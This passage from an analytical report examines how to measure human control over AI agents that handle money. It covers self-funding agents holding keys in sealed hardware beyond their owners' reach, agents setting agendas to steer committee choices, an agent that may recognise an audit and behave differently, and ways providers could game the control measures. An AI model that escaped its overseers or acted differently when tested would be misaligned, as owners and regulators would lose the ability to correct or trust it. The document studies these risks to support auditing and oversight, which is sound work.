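A newer set of agents from the same team, trading mostly with simulated money at live prices, also did poorly. In one week in August 2026, 15% of the active agents were ahead, compared with 53% of human accounts on the same exchange. The humans came from a leaderboard sample, which may have favoured successful traders. Barton and colleagues also replayed 416 recorded situations with leading AI models and found no statistically clear difference in the quality of their decisions, so a better model might not have helped. But these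 were short-term bets on volatile cryptocurrencies, which are hard for anybody to win, and the result may not hold for slower investing. The agents did better on positions they held for more than a day than on those they sold within an hour.

Better AI investors may also be harder to spot, because a private fund with a profitable AI has good reason to say little about it. *No human in the loop* (Knab, 2026) reports that Standard Signal, a New York hedge fund where AI handles every trade, is opening to outside investors after achieving a Sharpe ratio above 3. This ratio divides a fund's return above that of a safe investment by how much its returns fluctuate, and 1 would be a good result for most funds. If Standard Signal maintained this ratio with much more money, it would be a real example of an AI with an investment edge. Its investors would still own their stakes, but how much control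 they kept would depend on the terms for withdrawing their money.

Tokens tied to agents show how money can leave its original owners' reach and end up with other people. Yu and colleagues studied 11 projects in which an agent had a treasury and the public could buy a related token. By the end of February 2026, the treasuries were a combined $34.3 million ahead, while the 925,323 wallets that had held the tokens were a combined $191.7 million behind. The tokens gave holders no reliable share of the treasuries' gains, and prices had fallen by an average of 93% from their peaks, so selling usually meant a loss. However, the most successful 1% of profitable wallets made $1.81 billion, or 81.4% of all the gains. There is no sign in these figures that the agents kept the money for themselves, and the pattern looks much like other speculative bubbles.

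### Money that no human can withdraw

A wallet alone doesn't make an agent independent. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that a wallet lets an agent pay without waiting for approval, but whoever runs the agent's servers can still shut them down. Developers who want to remove that control can put the agent in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that even the machine's owner can't see inside. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* describes an early experiment that used this method to give an AI provably exclusive control of an Ethereum key and a Twitter account.

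Spore.fun, launched in December 2024, added reinvestment. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) describes how each agent created its own memecoin and used the money from it to rent computing power. If the coin's market value reached $500,000, the agent created a "child" with a slightly altered design and its own wallet. If the coin didn't reach that value in time, the agent was supposed to destroy itself and leave its remaining money to a shared treasury. An agent that kept succeeding could therefore have used its earnings to create more and more agents, with no owner withdrawing money.

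The original agent had 13 descendants over four generations, and by 18 May 2025 all of them were gone. Automated traders had hurt many launches by buying up new coins within moments, and the developers had to step in with fixes. The developers could also end any agent with a switch, and the social network X could suspend the accounts the agents needed to attract buyers. Hu and Rong conclude that the agents' independence was only provisional.

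The failures fit Davidson's expectation that AI systems would earn low wages and have nothing left to invest after paying for their own computing. Kulveit's side replied that companies face competition too, yet some earn well above their costs for decades because of their size or their networks of customers. Spore.fun was too small and too dependent on a memecoin craze to settle this, but it does show that holding its own key is not enough to make an agent without an owner rich.

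Stopping such an agent may not recover its money. If the only key is inside sealed hardware, switching the hardware off would stop the money from compounding under the agent's control, but could leave it where nobody, including its former owner, can use it.

Owners could also lose access through neglect. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that keeps trading after its owner dies or loses the key. Blockchain records look the same whether the owner is dead or asleep. If the agent runs out of money, it stops, but anyone can restart it by sending more. The paper is speculative design and doesn't estimate how often this would happen, but the steps are plausible. People already lose the keys to cryptocurrency wallets, and with an agent, the lost money could continue to be invested.

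In Hu and Fangting's fiction, the remedy is a 2035 rule requiring every agent on the Ethereum blockchain to have a human owner and a named heir. They suggest that a thief could get around it by bribing witnesses to declare a living owner dead, or that an agent could pay people to pass identity checks and pose as its heir. The companies that issue digital dollars might offer a simpler defence, because they can freeze the dollars in a particular wallet. That would stop an ownerless agent from investing them, though somebody would still have to decide who should inherit them.

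## Which combination of observations would tell the readings apart

An agent that holds its own key and has no living owner is easy to classify, but most agents that handle money share decisions with people, which makes it harder to tell who is deciding. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), of the US research organisation RAND, offer a way to quantify this in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. Their model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions.

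### Which groups can decide

A decisive coalition is a group whose members can settle a question if they all agree. It is minimal if it would lose that power if any member left. Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their composition, including how many members are human.

In a spending committee of five that decides by majority, any three members can approve a purchase, so there are ten minimal coalitions. The table shows the counts of these coalitions as AI systems take over seats.

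| AI seats | Only humans | Humans and AI | Only AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

With two AI seats, every winning group includes a human. But if the two AI systems vote together, they need only one human to join them, while the humans can outvote them only if all the humans agree. With three AI seats, the AI systems can approve a purchase alone and the humans can't.

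The size of the minimal coalitions stays at three throughout, so tracking only size would miss the change. Size does change with what Moon and Boudreaux call human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people take part. If two of five human members left and nobody replaced them, two people could decide instead of three. The other two pathways are AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems get seats, and agenda control, in which AI shapes the options that people see.

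In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Three AI seats may not meet that definition, because a human can still cast the deciding vote when the AI systems disagree. If the three were copies of one model that always voted alike, other winning groups would be possible under the rules but would never decide a vote. The definition also fits a company whose founder decides everything, where power is concentrated but no control has passed to AI, and even a group of five people who must all agree. Telling the readings apart therefore requires knowing who or what makes up the coalition.

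The power to change the committee also matters. If a human owner can remove the AI members next month, their majority is only delegated. If the committee votes on its own membership, three AI members could keep their seats indefinitely. The coalition counts measure people's present influence, but give little evidence of whether people could restore it.

AI systems rarely seem to have even an informal role in budget decisions. *rTaste* (2026), a paper on AI agents' research judgment, cites an assessment of four leading AI companies by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI risks. METR found no evidence that any of them relied on agents to make budget decisions or set research agendas. Because these companies use agents heavily, this is some evidence against an advanced loss of control, though it doesn't rule out agents influencing the people who set the budgets.

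### Control without a vote

An AI that only schedules the votes can sometimes choose the winner. Suppose a committee of five humans must choose between suppliers A, B and C.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | A | B | C |
| Two | B | C | A |
| One | C | A | B |

In head-to-head votes, A beats B by 3 to 2, B beats C by 4 to 1, and C beats A by 3 to 2. If the agent schedules B against C first, B wins and then loses to A. If it schedules A against B first, A wins and then loses to C. If it schedules A against C first, C wins and then loses to B. Whichever supplier the agent holds back until the second vote gets the contract, even though all ten minimal coalitions are entirely human.

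This has a precedent outside AI. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) began with a large flying club that had to choose its aircraft by majority vote at a single meeting. The researchers were members and had a chance to shape the agenda. They concluded that, within a range of circumstances, someone can control a group's decision by controlling only its agenda.

A supplier that would beat each of the others head-to-head wins whatever the order of votes. But an agent that prepares the shortlist can leave that supplier out. Boudreaux's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (RAND, 2026) calls agenda control the most subtle of the three pathways because people wouldn't know about the options they never saw. An auditor could test for it by adding a randomly chosen supplier that the agent rejected back to some shortlists and seeing how often the committee picks it.

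An agent's advice can have a similar effect even when people see every option. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial that Anthropic published in October 2026, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 professional analysts a coding agent and asked them to recommend whether to continue a policy. A coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour at each of four steps in the analysis, and again for the final recommendation. The analysts didn't know about the coin flips, and the agent argued honestly for the option it was assigned.

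On the four analytical steps, the analysts followed the agent's preference 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The agent's direct push on the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance. But in an exploratory analysis, the randomly assigned preferences alone predicted 82% of the recommendations. More than half of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent when explaining their choices.

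Both options were defensible, so agreeing with the agent wasn't a mistake, and people might resist more if their own money were at stake. The trial is still strong evidence that a human signature can hide a great deal of AI influence, but it doesn't show who benefits from that influence.

### What each reading predicts

The table sets out what to expect if each reading were right and the process were well under way.

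| Observation | Loss of control | Revocable delegation | Concentration | Does it discriminate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total agent spending | Rises | Rises | Rises | **No** |
| Revocation after known faults | Rare | Common | Common only where users have other providers | Yes |
| Time to stop spending | Long or unknown | Short | Short for the provider, perhaps longer for users | Partly |
| Cost of withdrawal | High | High if agents are useful | High, especially for leaving a provider | **No, unless split** |
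| Direction of errors | One-sided, for reasons nobody can explain or correct | Roughly balanced, or owners correct them | One-sided, towards the provider's partners | Yes |
| Final human demand | More payments lead back to no human | Payments lead back to humans | Payments lead back to humans | Only loss of control from the rest |
| Who receives the surplus | More goes to purposes no person chose | Mostly the agents' owners | Mostly the provider's owners | Yes |

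The cost of withdrawing an agent is more informative if an auditor can separate what the agent contributes from what the firm has lost by relying on it. Taking a long time to stop the agent may only show poor engineering, which could occur under any reading.

At an early stage, loss of control might look like revocable delegation in almost every row, so a good result this year is only modestly reassuring. Boudreaux puts most weight on trends, including how often people override AI recommendations, how long they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision an AI handles. A provider could easily log a steady fall in the time people spend on each approval, but people also decide faster once they trust a good product.

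Several observations together can separate readings that none of them separates alone. These probabilities are invented:

| Observation | Loss of control | Revocable delegation | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few owners revoke after a known fault | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Errors lean strongly one way | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| The provider's owners receive most of the surplus | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

For someone who starts by thinking the three readings equally likely, and treats them as the only options, few revocations and one-sided errors leave

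0.36 : 0.01 : 0.30

for loss of control, revocable delegation and concentration. Revocable delegation falls to about 1.5%, but the other two remain close, at 54% and 45%. Learning that the provider's owners receive most of the surplus changes the figures to

0.072 : 0.002 : 0.240

which puts concentration at 76% and loss of control at 23%.

Multiplying the probabilities in this way assumes that the observations are independent of one another under each reading, which will often be false. For example, a badly designed cancellation system could make revocations rare and stops slow, and an analyst who counted these as separate evidence would become too confident. The readings can also overlap or describe different industries, so it would be better to calculate for one market at a time than for the whole economy.

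### How to fool the measures

Companies could improve most of these figures without giving anyone more control. A provider could keep revocations low by never announcing its faults. It could report a fast stop by timing only its own agent's shutdown, while agents further along the chain are still spending. It could pass a final-demand test by paying an employee to request the output, and hide part of its surplus in fees to a related company.

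Total spending is probably the easiest figure to inflate, as when wallets on the Base blockchain paid themselves. Purchase audits can mislead if the provider chooses the sample, or if the agent recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently. A firm hoping to avoid regulation would understate the cost of withdrawal, and a provider arguing that agents are indispensable would overstate it.

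A provider would find it much harder to manipulate several measures at once than to manipulate one. If it hid its faults, an independent audit would still find rejected purchases. If it made cancellation difficult, its revocation rate might be low, but outside testers would record their failed attempts to cancel. An agenda-setting agent could keep its owner content by hiding better offers, but an auditor who restored those offers would find the difference. Each check has to be done by someone the provider doesn't pay, or at least can't dismiss for an unwelcome result.

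### What the existing trackers measure

Public tracking has focused on adoption, which is easier to measure than control. The public tracker *AI Delegation Curve* gives a single score from 0 to 100 for the share of consequential decisions made by AI. It covers nine areas, including hiring, customer support, credit decisions and algorithmic trading. Each area's score combines three or four indicators from sources such as company transparency reports, regulatory filings, surveys and benchmarks.

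The project is modeled on the Keeling Curve, the long record of atmospheric carbon dioxide. That curve tracks one physical quantity, but decisions to hide a comment and to refuse a mortgage have no common unit. Benchmarks also measure what AI can do rather than what people have delegated to it. More importantly, a bank that could switch off its credit model tomorrow would get the same score as one that couldn't.

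*Tracking AI Influence*, a public dashboard inspired by concern about gradual disempowerment, gathers news and indicators of AI's influence over the economy, culture and other parts of society. Influence is closer to control than adoption is, but AI's influence could grow in the same way whether or not people could take it back. The dashboard would be more useful for this question if it also recorded what happened when people tried to withdraw authority from AI.

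*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects to adoption measures because they combine uses that give people more power with uses that take it away. It suggests adding interviews with people who use AI and asking whether they can predict important features of a system's behaviour.

The closest thing to a measurement of human control comes from conversations with AI rather than purchases made by it. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) summarises *Who's in Charge?*, a paper that analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude. The paper reports cases in which the AI wrote complete scripts for personal decisions and users appeared to follow them word for word. Among conversations on which users had given feedback, those with the potential for disempowerment became more common over time, for reasons the researchers couldn't determine. This evidence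 concerns individuals' judgment and doesn't show whether a firm could stop using its AI purchasing agent.

*The AI Power Disparity Index* proposes a combined measure of how much power different organisations have over AI. It would usefully complement the trackers above, which might not show concentration even if one company supplied every agent. RAND is also developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model affects human decision-making. An audit at release could test for agenda control, but some effects, such as lost skills, appear only after years of use.

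### Drills, audits and payment reports

The missing evidence is mostly about what happens when people try to take authority back. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, and the most direct test is to restore it briefly.

In an announced withdrawal drill, a firm would give its employees a week's notice, then have them make all the purchases in one category without the agent for a week. It would record how many orders went out on time, what they cost compared with the agent's usual prices, and which steps nobody knew how to do. In an unannounced drill, an outside tester would revoke a mandate at a random moment and record the time of the last payment anywhere in the chain. The tester could use a special mandate with a $100 limit to limit the cost of a failure. Some drills should use real mandates, with the owner's prior consent,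 because a provider might learn to recognise the special ones.

Unannounced drills could also test the staff. If employees placed 95% of orders on time after a week's warning and 60% without it, the firm would know its backup depended on preparation. Hospitals and similar organisations would need to exclude critical supplies, and someone would need the authority to end each drill early.

A regulator could also have every firm in a trade switch off its purchasing agents for the same week. If firms lost much less than when each stopped alone, competition would account for part of the loss from stopping alone. But most customers probably couldn't change supplier within a week, so the test could underestimate the effect of competition. It also couldn't show what would happen after the staff who remembered the old methods had retired.

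Drills have to be numerous because serious failures may be rare. If none of n randomly chosen drills fails, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is roughly

3 / n

Thirty successful drills are therefore compatible with a failure rate of 10%, while 300 would bring the limit down to about 1%.

Auditing a sample of purchases would provide the evidence on errors. Owners could predict what the agent had chosen before judging each purchase. An owner who approves nearly everything but can't predict any of it may be relying more on the agent's judgment than on their own. For a small part of the sample, auditors would also trace what the sellers bought and where their profits went, to find out whether the purchases ultimately served human demand and who received the surplus.

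Each month, payment networks would report the number and value of agent payments for each large provider, along with counts of active mandates, revocations, failed attempts to revoke, payments after revocation, and disputes. The networks would need a common marker for agent payments and common definitions of each event. These reports would cover far more transactions than any audit, but they would miss any spending that bypasses the networks.

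### Who could require it, and at what price

No single body could run the whole programme. Central banks and payment regulators could require the network reports, and card networks could make the agent marker a condition of using their systems. Securities regulators could require drills from funds that use agents to trade, since US brokers must already have controls that limit their trading. Competition authorities are better placed to examine providers' fees and profits. Governments could start with their own purchasing departments, where they need no new power over private firms.

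Moon and Boudreaux suggest that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could add coalition composition to the AI risks it measures. They also want policymakers to consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for critical infrastructure, military applications and democratic government. A minimum number of human seats would be easy to check, but the five humans choosing between suppliers A, B and C would satisfy any such rule even though the agent chose the winner.

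The direct costs look manageable. If 1,000 firms each reviewed 40 purchases, at ten minutes a purchase and $30 an hour, each round of audits would take about 6,700 hours and cost $200,000 in staff time, or $800,000 a year for four rounds. If a one-week drill cost each firm $5,000, roughly in line with the wholesaler's extra monthly costs, one drill a year would add $5 million. These invented figures leave out the auditors, the work of tracing sellers' purchases, and any customers lost during drills. The networks would also have to change their software, though Stripe already records why each of its payment tokens ended.

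The loss of privacy could be more serious. A household's purchases can reveal an illness, a pregnancy or a religion, and a useful audit also needs the instructions behind them. Network reports can avoid most of this risk by publishing only totals and leaving out very small groups. For audits, owners could review purchases on their own devices and send the auditor only their scores. That would protect their privacy well, but the auditor couldn't check whether an owner had approved all the purchases without looking at them.

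Tracing final demand is the most intrusive part, because auditors would have to follow each purchase through the confidential records of several companies. They would need legal authority to see those records and a duty not to disclose them. They could limit the work to a few hundred purchases a year, which might reveal a large shift away from human demand but not a small one.

Making the audits voluntary would ease the privacy problem but bias the sample. Owners who volunteer are probably more attentive than the rest, so their results would make human control look stronger than it is. Requiring firms above a certain size to take part would avoid some of that bias without opening households' records, but evidence about household agents would then come only from the network totals and from volunteers.
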